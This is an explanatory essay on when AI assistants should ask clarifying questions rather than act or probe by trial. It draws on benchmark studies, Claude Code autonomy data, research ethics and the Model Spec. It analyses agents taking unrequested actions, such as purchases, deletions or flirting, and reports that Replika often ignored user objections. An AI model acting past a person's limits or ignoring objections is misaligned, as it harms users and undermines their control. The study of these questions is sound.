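In MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but about three-quarters of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. Information about inputs helped less at first, but its benefit faded more slowly. Agents succeeded 12% of the time with or without information about constraints. There were too few cases involving context to show a pattern.

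Gulati and colleagues explain the difference between goals and inputs by how much of the work depends on each. If C is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information, then

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

Suppose an assistant is arranging a party and doesn't know it is for children. Nearly everything it books depends on this, so C rises quickly. Not knowing which shop the person prefers for balloons affects only one order. An answer worth $7 at the start is worth at most $2.80 once 60% of the work depends on it. The formula assumes the assistant can't undo any of its work, so it fits a non-refundable deposit better than a draft guest list.

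Their results don't fully support their summary, which says that a clarification of any type after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for those that never learned it, and late information about inputs and constraints also helped. Only the MCP-Atlas result for inputs at 90% is clearly below the baseline, by 8 points, or about two of 28 cases.

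The samples are generally small. For example, the fall from 78% to 50% for goals in MCP-Atlas is a fall from 14 of 18 cases to 9. In SWE-Bench Pro, some code repairs took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. This makes the benchmark look less sensitive to timing than it may be. In the third set of tests, TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, and the timing of information about goals had no reliable effect.

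Still, an agent should probably check the goal early, since information about the goal was most useful at the 10% mark in both MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro. This can conflict with the earlier advice to wait until the person isn't busy. A question about which shop to use can wait until the person is free, but if the assistant doesn't know what the party is for, it should interrupt or put off the bookings.

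Gulati and colleagues also ran three models for 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks with something missing, and let the models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of the tasks, which Gulati and colleagues describe as too much. Every task was missing some information, though, so that rate is not obviously excessive. Gulati and colleagues also conclude that no model asked at the best time for any type of information, but they base the best time mostly on the other two sets of tests, since timing made little difference in this one. Asking about goals late is probably still a weakness, but this experiment doesn't show how much harm it does.

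### Several agents and one person

An early question helps only if someone is free to answer it. A person who runs several agents at once may find three questions waiting, and answering one delays the other two. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, discussed earlier, works out how the agents should share that person's attention.

In the model, each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search existing records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. While a question is waiting, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

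Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance drops to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and about 2% after five. At some point the agent does better to ask, and that point comes later when interrupting the person is worse. In one example from the paper, the agent asks at once if an interruption is 1.5 times as bad as a period of delay, but searches three times first if it is 8 times as bad.

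An agent with other work to do can do better by asking sooner, because it can work while it waits for a reply. An agent with nothing else to do loses time by waiting, so it may as well search for the answer first. With one choice of penalties, adding a single unit of other work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer a question. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

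The order of the answers is harder to get right. Suppose a person has three agents working for them and is always available:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Booking a plumber | $4.00 | 75% |
| B. Ordering a gift | $1.00 | 10% |
| C. Choosing a paint colour | $0.50 | 0% |

A search costs 1 cent, sending a question costs 5 cents, and answering it costs another 5 cents. While the person answers one agent, the others can search.

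With only A and B, the person should answer A first. B's search then has a 90% chance of failing, in which case B costs another $1.10, or 99 cents on average. If the person answers B first, A has a 25% chance of costing another $4.10, or just over $1.02 on average.

Adding C reverses the order. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both still need an answer from them, and the remaining cost averages $2.04. If they answer B first, A will probably be resolved without them, leaving them free to answer C, and the average falls to $1.75. Adding C doesn't change A or B, so a system that scored each question only by its own task would rank A and B the same way with or without C, and would be wrong in one of the two cases.

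Finding the exact best order becomes impractical with many agents. The paper instead calculates what each task would cost if it had the person to itself, then adds the extra cost of sharing the person for each pair of tasks. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two agents that can only wait have delay costs of $4 and $1 per period. The second agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds $2.

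In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's total cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than when agents always asked and never searched, 29% lower than when each agent worked until it got stuck, searched once and then asked, and 31% lower than when agents asked in random order.

Most of that saving comes from each agent making a sensible choice for itself, rather than from sharing. The paper also tested a version in which each agent weighs searching against asking but ignores the other agents, and the full method's cost was only 1.1% lower. Coordination adds little with three or four tasks but becomes more valuable as the number of tasks grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12%.

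Language-model agents also carried out some procurement tasks under the same rules, with a script that always answered correctly standing in for the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the full method cost 11% less on average than the version that ignored other agents. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks with widely varying results, though the model had predicted a similar saving of 9%.

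In the model, the only drawback of a search is the computing time it takes. But a household assistant might have to search someone's email, which most of the coding-agent users in the survey described earlier would never allow. For them, the search could be more intrusive than the question it replaces.

The agents in this model also never act on a guess, so they can't probe. The paper suggests adding probing, along with the risk of having to redo the task, in future work. REVOIR compares asking with acting and being corrected, but it has only one agent and no records to search. A household assistant would need to weigh all these options together.

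### How often Claude Code asks

These studies use simulated or scripted users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops to ask real users something and how often they interrupt it. It covers 500,000 interactive sessions and counts by turn, which is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Accounts of the main result make different comparisons. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post by Kostov that appears to reproduce the company's own summary, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

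Both claims can be true. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI agents, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, a ratio of 2.3. If the 16.4% is right, Anthropic's comparison implies that Claude Code asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

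These percentages aren't comparable with the 52% for GPT-5.2, which is a share of sessions. If every session had four turns, each with an independent 16.4% chance of a question, about half of the sessions would include at least one question.

Many of the stops were not about what the user wanted. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
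|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
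| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of the interruptions are objections, since users also stop the agent when they have what they need. Other objections never show up as interruptions, because the user wasn't watching, or waited until the turn ended and then complained or fixed the problem. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often Claude Code crossed a limit or failed to ask when it should have.

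Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also says that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. A stronger test would be to let the agent continue without an answer in a random sample of cases where it was about to ask, and measure how often the user minded the result.

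People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without any approvals rose from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

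Letting an agent run and correcting it later wastes little work when the user notices mistakes quickly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who was watching could usually stop a mistake before much work depended on it. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A wrong guess at the start of such a turn can affect most of an hour's work before the user sees the result.

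## Is it fair to learn at one person's expense?

When an assistant tries a $40 purchase to find out whether the next 19 would be welcome, the same person takes the risk and stands to gain. They may lose $30, but the odds are in their favour, and someone who understood those odds would probably agree to the trial. A developer can also use one person's reaction to improve the product. That person still takes the risk, but later users and the company benefit.

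A total of costs and benefits doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose a developer makes an unrequested $40 purchase for each of 100 new users, who will use the assistant only once. Using the earlier figures, 70 of them gain $10 each and 30 lose $30 each, for a net loss of $200. If the results make the service worth 10 cents more to each of 10,000 later users, the overall total is a gain of $800. But the 30 people who lost $30 never get it back, and all 100 had good reason to refuse the purchase, since they could each expect to lose $2 on average.

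A defender of such tests could reply that people take turns. Someone who bears one test benefits from hundreds that other people bore, so everyone may come out ahead. This argument holds only for people who keep using the product, and only if the tests are spread fairly evenly. An algorithm that minimises the total loss may not spread them evenly.

### Who does the exploring

Search engines and news sites routinely show people options of uncertain quality and record whether they click. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe this as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would be better off seeing the option that currently looks best.

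They also show that one group's presence can make another group worse off. In their example, an algorithm sends drivers over one of two bridges and favours the one it has less data on, because that one might turn out to be faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but a few can use either. When the algorithm serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends those few over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the drivers with a choice when the top bridge is faster and helps them when the bottom one is.

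The harm in this example is tiny. With a million drivers, only about 2,500 have a choice, and taking the wrong bridge lowers each one's reward by a thousandth of the reward scale. The gap between the bridges has to be that small for the algorithm to keep confusing them. Baek and Farias (2021) point out in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that if the gap stays fixed while the number of drivers grows, the majority's presence can only help in the long run.

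Baek and Farias found a more persistent problem. Suppose two groups of shoppers can try a new delivery service that is in fact worth nothing to either. Group A's usual service is worth 50 cents an order and group B's is worth 70 cents, so each trial costs A less. The plan with the lowest total loss gives all the trials to A, and B learns from them without losing anything.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A common type of algorithm gives each option an optimistic score, which rises slowly while the option goes untried and drops after a disappointing trial. Group A tries the new service whenever the service's score passes 50 cents, and those trials lower the score before it reaches 70 cents. In a simulation with these values, group B almost stopped trying the bad option after about 200 rounds.

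Baek and Farias suggest choosing the plan that maximises

log(A's gain) + log(B's gain)

where a group's gain is how much less it loses than if it had learned alone. A plan that leaves either group with no gain scores minus infinity. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950 from four conditions. One is that groups in identical positions should gain equally.

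If each order's value varies randomly with a standard deviation of $1, recognising a gap of d dollars takes about (2/d²) × ln T trials over T orders. Each trial costs d, so a group learning alone loses (2/d) × ln T. The table gives the long-run losses as multiples of ln T:

| Plan | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total loss | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
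| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Under the plan with the lowest total loss, group A gains nothing from sharing its data. Baek and Farias prove that in settings like this one, such a plan never benefits the group whose best option is worth least. Under Nash bargaining, A does about three-quarters of the trials and both groups gain, but the total loss is 10% higher. In the 3,000-round simulation, it was 4.7% higher.

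The extra loss from a fairer plan can be much smaller. Baek and Farias used records of about 5,700 patients to model how a system would learn to dose warfarin, a blood thinner that can be dangerous at the wrong dose. Under the plan with the lowest total loss, pooling data reduced the losses of two racial groups by about 93% but those of the third by only 10%. Nash bargaining increased the third group's reduction to 31%, while the total loss rose by 1%. These are long-run calculations from past records, and no patients were dosed this way.

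Even so, sharing trials fairly between groups doesn't compensate individuals. A patient who gets the wrong dose doesn't benefit when the next patient of the same race gets the right one.

One remedy is to stop deliberate experiments and always choose what looks best for the current user. This greedy approach can fail badly because it may never try a good option that looked bad at first. But Raghavan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it does almost as well as any other method if users' circumstances vary enough, and that the harm to minorities then nearly vanishes. An assistant whose users already order things at many different prices may learn plenty from those orders. But if nobody orders anything above $30, it won't learn whether users would pay $40.

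### Guessing what most people want

An assistant can also guess a person's unknown preferences from what most other people prefer. This spares the person questions and tests, but it works badly for someone with unusual tastes.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this choice. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Individuals also differ from their group on each preference with some probability p. The AI asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's score is

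n − k − wrong guesses

so each question costs as much as one wrong guess. Because the preferences are related, one answer can improve all the remaining guesses.

Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the larger group, and p is 5%. The average scores are:

| | Typical user | Atypical user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| One question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

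An AI that maximises the average score asks no questions and guesses almost all of an atypical user's preferences wrong. One question would raise an atypical user's score by 7.6 points but lower each typical user's by 1.4, and typical users are nine times as numerous. With 30 preferences to guess instead of ten, the same question would improve more guesses and raise the overall average from 25.8 to 26.2, so the AI would ask it even without giving fairness any special weight.

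Park and colleagues also consider AIs that give extra weight to badly served users. As this weight increases, the AI may at first ask more questions, but eventually it asks fewer. Each question lowers everyone's score by a point, and no answer can rule out the chance that a person disagrees with every remaining guess. If only the worst outcome counts, the AI therefore stops asking. Instead, it mixes typical and atypical guesses so that fewer people disagree with all of them.

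To test their ideas on real preferences, Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as likes and the other eight as dislikes, and counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average score but left large inequalities. The best number rose to nine when they gave strong weight to avoiding inequality, and to all ten when they gave it even more.

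The last result depends on how the system guesses. Asking all ten questions gives everyone a score of 7. But everyone has exactly two likes, so guessing that each person dislikes all ten kinds would give everyone 8, without any questions or inequality. Park and colleagues' system always filled in the most likely preferences, even as the weight on fairness grew, although in their theory the best way to guess changes with that weight. The experiment still supports the broader point that the right number of questions depends on how much inequality matters.

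Another assumption in the model is that a question burdens every user equally. An optional settings page would spare typical users a question they don't need, but atypical users would have to know that the page exists.

### What consent protects

Rules for research on people usually start from the three principles of the 1978 Belmont Report by a US national commission. University of Chicago course slides summarise them as respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which means doing no harm and maximising benefits relative to risks; and justice, which rules out exploitation. Adding up burdens and benefits covers only part of beneficence, and it leaves out whether people agreed and whether the same people keep bearing the burdens.

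The case for asking people before experimenting on them rests on several premises:

- People are entitled to decide whether to take a risk for someone else's benefit.
- The experiment exposes them to a risk they would not otherwise face.
- The experimenter gains by going ahead, so should not decide on their behalf.
- Asking them is practical.

A well-known test case is Facebook's experiment on 689,003 users, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week in January 2012, the company showed some users fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative posts. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The reverse happened to those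 who saw fewer negative posts.

Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. The journal later published an expression of concern. According to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback*, it acknowledged that participants may not have known about the study and had no chance to opt out.

The premise about added risk is the weakest here, because the effects were slight and an algorithm was already choosing what people saw. But a small average effect can hide a larger one on a few vulnerable people, and the study offered participants no obvious benefit. Asking for consent was also practical. Telling people exactly what would change might have spoiled the results, but Facebook could have asked whether they were willing to take part in research on their feeds and explained the details afterwards.

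Hancock, one of the researchers, later said the biggest problem was probably that Facebook had violated people's expectations. In CIO's *Algorithms and experiments make strange bedfellows at SXSW*, Hancock said users thought of Facebook as a platform, and "platforms don't experiment on people". Hancock also argued that such experiments don't always require consent when the risk is minimal.

Whether US regulations apply to an experiment depends partly on its purpose. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) explains that the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, usually covers only work meant to produce general knowledge. If Facebook had run the same test only for its own use, the rule would not have applied. A company can therefore avoid the rule by keeping the results to itself, even though the test affects users in the same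 way.

### When the product runs the experiments

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, applied the same three principles to AI systems that experiment on people autonomously. They were particularly concerned about transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on, and warned that some common safeguards are hard to apply to such systems.

Asking for consent is harder with these systems than in an A/B test, where a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product and can describe both in advance. In an escalating probe, each amount depends on the person's reaction to the last, so nobody can list the tests beforehand. The developer could still give people a real choice by describing the procedure and setting a ceiling, as in "The assistant may try purchases of up to $60 to learn what you are happy with."

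If the developer trains a shared model on users' reactions, one person's silence can also harm other people. Suppose again that 30% of users mind a $40 purchase and 40% of those say so. The developer sees objections from only 12% of users, so the purchase seems worth 0.88 × $10 − 0.12 × $30 = $5.20 on average, when it actually loses $2. If the model learns to make this purchase for 10,000 people, they lose $20,000 in total. The people who kept quiet never agreed to speak for anyone else, and unless the developer told them, they couldn't have known that their silence would count as approval.

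### The case for testing without asking

Products change constantly, with or without experiments. Michelle Meyer, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing version A on everyone on a hunch. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to see risk in experiments but not in untested changes made by powerful people.

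If the developer in the example had switched on $40 purchases for all 10,000 users, the expected loss would have been $20,000. A test on 100 people has an expected loss of $200 and could prevent the rest. This is a strong argument for testing when the change would otherwise go ahead untested, but a weaker one when the developer could leave the feature off or ask 100 people whether they want to try it.

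Researchers disagree about how widespread the dislike of experiments is. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original finding, but after testing six variations they concluded that it was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, question whether those results justify that conclusion. People's dislike of experiments doesn't show that experiments are wrong, though people may have good reasons for disliking them, such as distrust of the company.

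Some tests also protect people. Keegan and Matias (2015), in *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science*, consider an online community where one group harasses another. Testing a deterrent puts the harassers at risk for the benefit of their targets, and the harassers would have every reason to refuse. Keegan and Matias note that managers who introduce such measures without evaluating them have less evidence for ethical decisions. They also say that A/B tests are too frequent and widespread for users to give informed consent to each one.

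Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that attracted the most clicks. If it had asked for consent to each one, a user who took 20 seconds per request would have spent nearly 14 minutes on experiments that could hardly hurt them. Users would soon tire of the requests and approve them without reading, and even careful readers might agree only because refusing feels awkward.

These arguments justify running harmless tests without asking each person, but not keeping the tests secret. In Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, nearly 40% of users said transparency mattered most to them in social media experiments, more than chose any other factor, including the research's purpose and effects. A general notice with a way to opt out is little burden to users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends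 getting informed consent for experiments that involve sensitive subjects or possible deception, or explaining the experiment afterwards if advance notice would spoil it.

The developer could also pay for the harm. In the first example, refunding the 30 people who each lost $30 would cost $900, which is less than the $1,000 that later users gain. Having to pay for each crossing would also give the developer a reason to run fewer and smaller tests. But a refund can't undo the harm of the assistant sending a private message to the wrong person, so the developer should ask before running a test that could do such harm.

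## When should an AI ask rather than probe?

An assistant can decide whether to ask by comparing what a question would cost the person with what they can expect to lose if it acts without asking. The comparison needs six numbers:

- p, the chance that the action crosses the person's limit
- L, the harm each time it does
- c, the cost of correcting things once the person objects
- q, the cost of a question
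- r, the chance that a crossing draws an objection
- n, the number of times the assistant would take the action

Suppose the person does mind. The first crossing then happens for certain. The second happens only if the person kept quiet about the first, which has a chance of 1 − r, the third only if they kept quiet twice, and so on. The expected number of crossings is

1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

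Each crossing costs L. The chance that the person objects at some point is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and the correction then costs c. Multiplying by the chance that the person minds at all gives

cost of probing = p × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) × (L/r + c)

If the person answers truthfully, asking costs only q. The assistant should therefore ask when the cost of probing is higher than q.

### Two reversals

Suppose an assistant would repeat an action ten times, and p is the probability that the person minds it. As invented numbers, let each crossing (doing something the person minds) cost $20, a correction $2 and a question $1. If the person objects to every crossing, probing has an expected cost of $22 × p, so asking is cheaper when p is above 4.5%. If the person objects to only 40% of crossings, someone who minds will experience about 2.5 of them on average. The expected cost of probing rises to $51.69 × p, and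 asking is cheaper when p is above about 1.9%.

At p = 2%, then, the assistant should probe if people always object, since the expected cost is 44 cents. If they object 40% of the time, probing costs $1.03 and the assistant should ask instead. This second choice is very close, and it also depends on the number of repetitions. With six instead of ten, probing would cost 99 cents and be the better choice. When people always object, the number of repetitions makes no difference, since the assistant stops after the first.

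Now suppose the person doesn't read the question properly. If they catch a share a of the bad requests, the assistant goes ahead with the rest, and

cost of asking = q + (1 − a) × cost of probing

If the person catches 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, asking costs $1.89 and probing costs $1.03, so the assistant should go back to probing. At that catch rate, asking is cheaper only when p is above 14%. For asking to be cheaper when p is 2%, the person would have to catch 97% of the bad requests.

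Even the $1.89 may be too low, because it assumes that someone who approved an action by mistake will object to it 40% of the time. They may object less often because they feel they have no right to complain. If their objection rate falls to 10%, asking costs $3.27, more than three times as much as not asking.

### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that each crossing has an independent 40% chance of drawing an objection. If instead 40% of people always object and 60% never do, probing at p = 2% costs $2.58 rather than $1.03, and asking costs less than probing when p is above 0.8%. The second assumption is probably closer to how people behave, so the rule as written leads to too much probing.

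It also assumes that the assistant stops when the person objects. Replika often didn't, according to its reviewers. If a system ignores objections, each of the n repetitions causes harm L, whatever r is.

One question has to settle all ten actions. If the assistant had to ask before each one, the questions would cost $10, and asking would be worthwhile only above 19%. But a question that covers all ten is closer to a standing rule and carries the same risk that the person agrees to something broader than they had in mind.

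The assistant also needs a decent estimate of p. If it estimates p at 1% when the true value is 3%, it will expect probing to cost 52 cents and go ahead, but the actual expected cost is $1.55. An assistant whose estimates are unreliable in this range should probably ask more often than the formula implies, because underestimating p can cost the person far more than one unnecessary question.

### Doing nothing

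So far the assistant has only had two options. Horvitz's thresholds for LookOut include a third, which is to leave the person alone.

Horvitz starts from the probability that the user wants the action, so the scale runs the opposite way to p. The expected utility of acting is a straight line on this scale, rising from the utility of an unwanted action at 0% to that of a wanted one at 100%. The expected utility of doing nothing is another straight line, and the two cross at a probability that Horvitz calls p*. Below p* the system should do nothing, and above it the system should act. If a correct decision to do nothing counts as zero, and a missed chance to help does too,

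p* = loss from an unwanted action / (loss from an unwanted action + gain from a wanted one)

Asking adds a third line, which usually lies above the line for acting at the left end and below it at the right end. If the question is a small enough burden, this line passes above the point where the other two cross, and two thresholds replace p*, with asking best between them. If the burden is too great, the line passes below that point, and the system should never ask.

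Suppose a welcome action is worth $1 to the person each time, or $10 over the ten repetitions. With 40% of crossings drawing an objection and no option of asking, p* is 51.69 / 61.69, or about 84%. The assistant should act if the chance of a crossing is below 16% and do nothing otherwise. The table shows what happens when it can also ask, with the thresholds turned back into chances of a crossing:

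| Crossings that draw an objection | Bad requests the person catches | Act without asking | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Below 4.5% | 4.5% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 40% | All | Below 1.9% | 1.9% to 90% | Above 90% |
| All | 13.6% | Below 31% | Never | Above 31% |
| 40% | 13.6% | Below 14.2% | 14.2% to 16.5% | Above 16.5% |

When a person answers carelessly, there is almost no range of crossing probabilities in which asking is worthwhile. The assistant more often acts without asking when a crossing is unlikely, and at higher probabilities it gives up on many actions that it could have offered to someone who reads the questions. At a 50% chance of a crossing, it asks a careful person but neither asks nor acts for a careless one.

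Horvitz points out that when designers or users set the thresholds directly, their choice still implies some utilities. Suppose a user tells an assistant to act without asking only when it is at least 98% sure. If a question costs $1 and a correction costs $2, that threshold fits someone who loses $48 per crossing and always objects, but also someone who loses about $19 per crossing and objects 40% of the time. Users who rarely object are likely to set the threshold too low if they consider only how bad a mistake would be.

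### Which costs each method leaves out

Active learning, safe exploration and conversational clarification each use only some of these numbers.

| Method | What it counts as cost | Who pays | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The number of questions, or a price per question that the designer sets | The person who answers, who also bears any uncounted harm if the system tests real actions | Answers are informative, and less uncertainty leads to better choices | It can prefer a question whose answer changes nothing, and it treats a crossing as one more data point |
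| Safe exploration | Breaking the constraint | The person who goes without help, and whoever provides the scores or answers | A safe place to start, accurate feedback, and usually a margin that changes gradually | Limits that start near zero, sudden jumps in harm, and people who keep quiet |
| Clarification by value of information | The question, plus the loss from acting on a wrong guess | The user, at prices that the designer or user sets | Good guesses about what the user might want, and honest answers | Polite or careless answers, and mistakes that nobody corrects |

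Active learning usually sets L to zero, which is harmless when the questions are about imagined purchases. Safe exploration in effect makes L so large that no amount of saved time could justify a likely crossing. This is more appropriate when the risk is an emptied bank account than when it is an unwanted blender.

Clarification methods come closest to the rule because they weigh the effort of answering a question against the harm of a wrong action. Dong and colleagues name three factors that should decide whether an assistant asks: how ambiguous the request is, how serious a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands. These correspond roughly to p, L and q. Their method doesn't include r or n. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do allow for corrections, but in effect they set r to 1. In the worked example, that assumption alone changed the choice from asking to probing.

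### Four cases

The rule is easiest to judge on decisions that differ in more than price. The dollar figures in these cases are guesses, and some are hard to take seriously as prices.

**A reversible formatting choice.** An assistant writes a weekly summary and doesn't know whether the reader would mind bullet points. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they would. Each summary in a layout they dislike costs them 10 cents, fixing the layout costs 5 cents, and a 20-second question costs 17 cents. The assistant can probe by using bullet points and waiting for an objection. If the reader always objects to a layout they dislike, probing has an expected cost of 6 cents over ten summaries, so the assistant should just pick a layout. But people put up with layouts they dislike. If the reader objects only 10% of the time, the expected cost rises to 27 cents, and the assistant should ask.

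The assistant could also make objecting easier by adding a line saying that it can switch to paragraphs. If this raised the objection rate to 40%, probing would cost 12 cents and the assistant could skip the question. But Schlund and colleagues' results suggest that the increase might be much smaller.

An assistant finds a folder of photos that look like duplicates. Deleting them would save the person $2 in storage, but would cost them $500 if these were the only copies. The deletion happens once and can't be corrected, so r and c drop out, and asking a $1 question is better than deleting whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. At 1%, the expected cost is $5 for deleting, $1 for asking, and $1.98 in forgone savings for leaving the photos alone.

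If the person catches only 13.6% of bad requests, asking costs $5.32, and the assistant should leave the photos where they are. Moving them to a folder that empties after 30 days would be better still. If nine people in ten would notice a mistake in time and spend $2 fixing it, the expected cost of moving the photos is about 52 cents, less than the cost of a question that someone reads carefully. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at a likely week instead of choosing a day, which Horvitz describes as "doing less" but doing it correctly.

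**An intimate remark.** A companion chatbot could find out whether a user welcomes flirting by trying it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user minds, in which case each remark does $20 of harm and has a 20% chance of drawing an objection. If the chatbot would make ten remarks unless the user objected, the expected cost of probing is about $27. Asking "Would you like me to flirt with you?" may be unwelcome too. But if the question has a 15% chance of doing $10 of harm, its expected cost is only $1.67, including the user's time to answer.

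Whether to ask or do nothing now depends on how much the user would gain from a welcome remark. If each one is worth 20 cents, doing nothing costs only $1.40, and the chatbot should wait for the user to raise the subject or change a setting. If each is worth $1, doing nothing costs $7, and the chatbot should ask. Probing isn't the best choice at any plausible value unless nearly everyone welcomes the remark.

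If a question may upset the person, the expected harm belongs in q, the cost of asking, along with the time it takes. If "What is the most I should spend to keep your dog alive?" has a 40% chance of causing $30 worth of distress, its expected cost is $12.17, including 17 cents for time. A narrower question about one $900 operation might cost $2, so the assistant could ask about six separate vet bills for less than the cost of the broad question. Booking the operation without asking is worse than asking either question, because a 10% chance of a $900 mistake has an expected cost of $90.

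If a question cost $12.17, asking in the original example would be worthwhile only when p was above about 24%. A designer can make some questions less burdensome by letting people ignore them. If a user didn't respond to LookOut's question, the program displayed an apology and disappeared without scheduling anything. It waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted the appointment. LookOut treated silence as a no, whereas the countdown Yan suggests treats it as a yes, which is reasonable for the bullet points but not for the photos or the flirting.

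### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It also asks for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. This advice is consistent with the rule of asking when p or L is high.

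In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in unstated details on their own rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the new edition with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, GPT should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and should cover several readings of an ambiguous question where it can. It should also check when it expects the user might not endorse a request on reflection.

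In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT can help users think a decision through but must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For a $40 purchase, this would mean that a 98% chance that the user would approve does not count as approval. The rule, by contrast, lets the assistant act on a prediction whenever the expected harm is small enough.

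Two other changes affect how a model should weigh the harm. GPT must now treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, so a model can't set L to zero just because it suspects that no real person is involved. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this, but there is a good case for letting users waive limits that concern only them.

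Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness in guidance about asking, because most people would agree that an assistant should check before deleting every file and shouldn't check before choosing a font. Guidance needs to cover the cases in between, where a phrase like "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide when to check.

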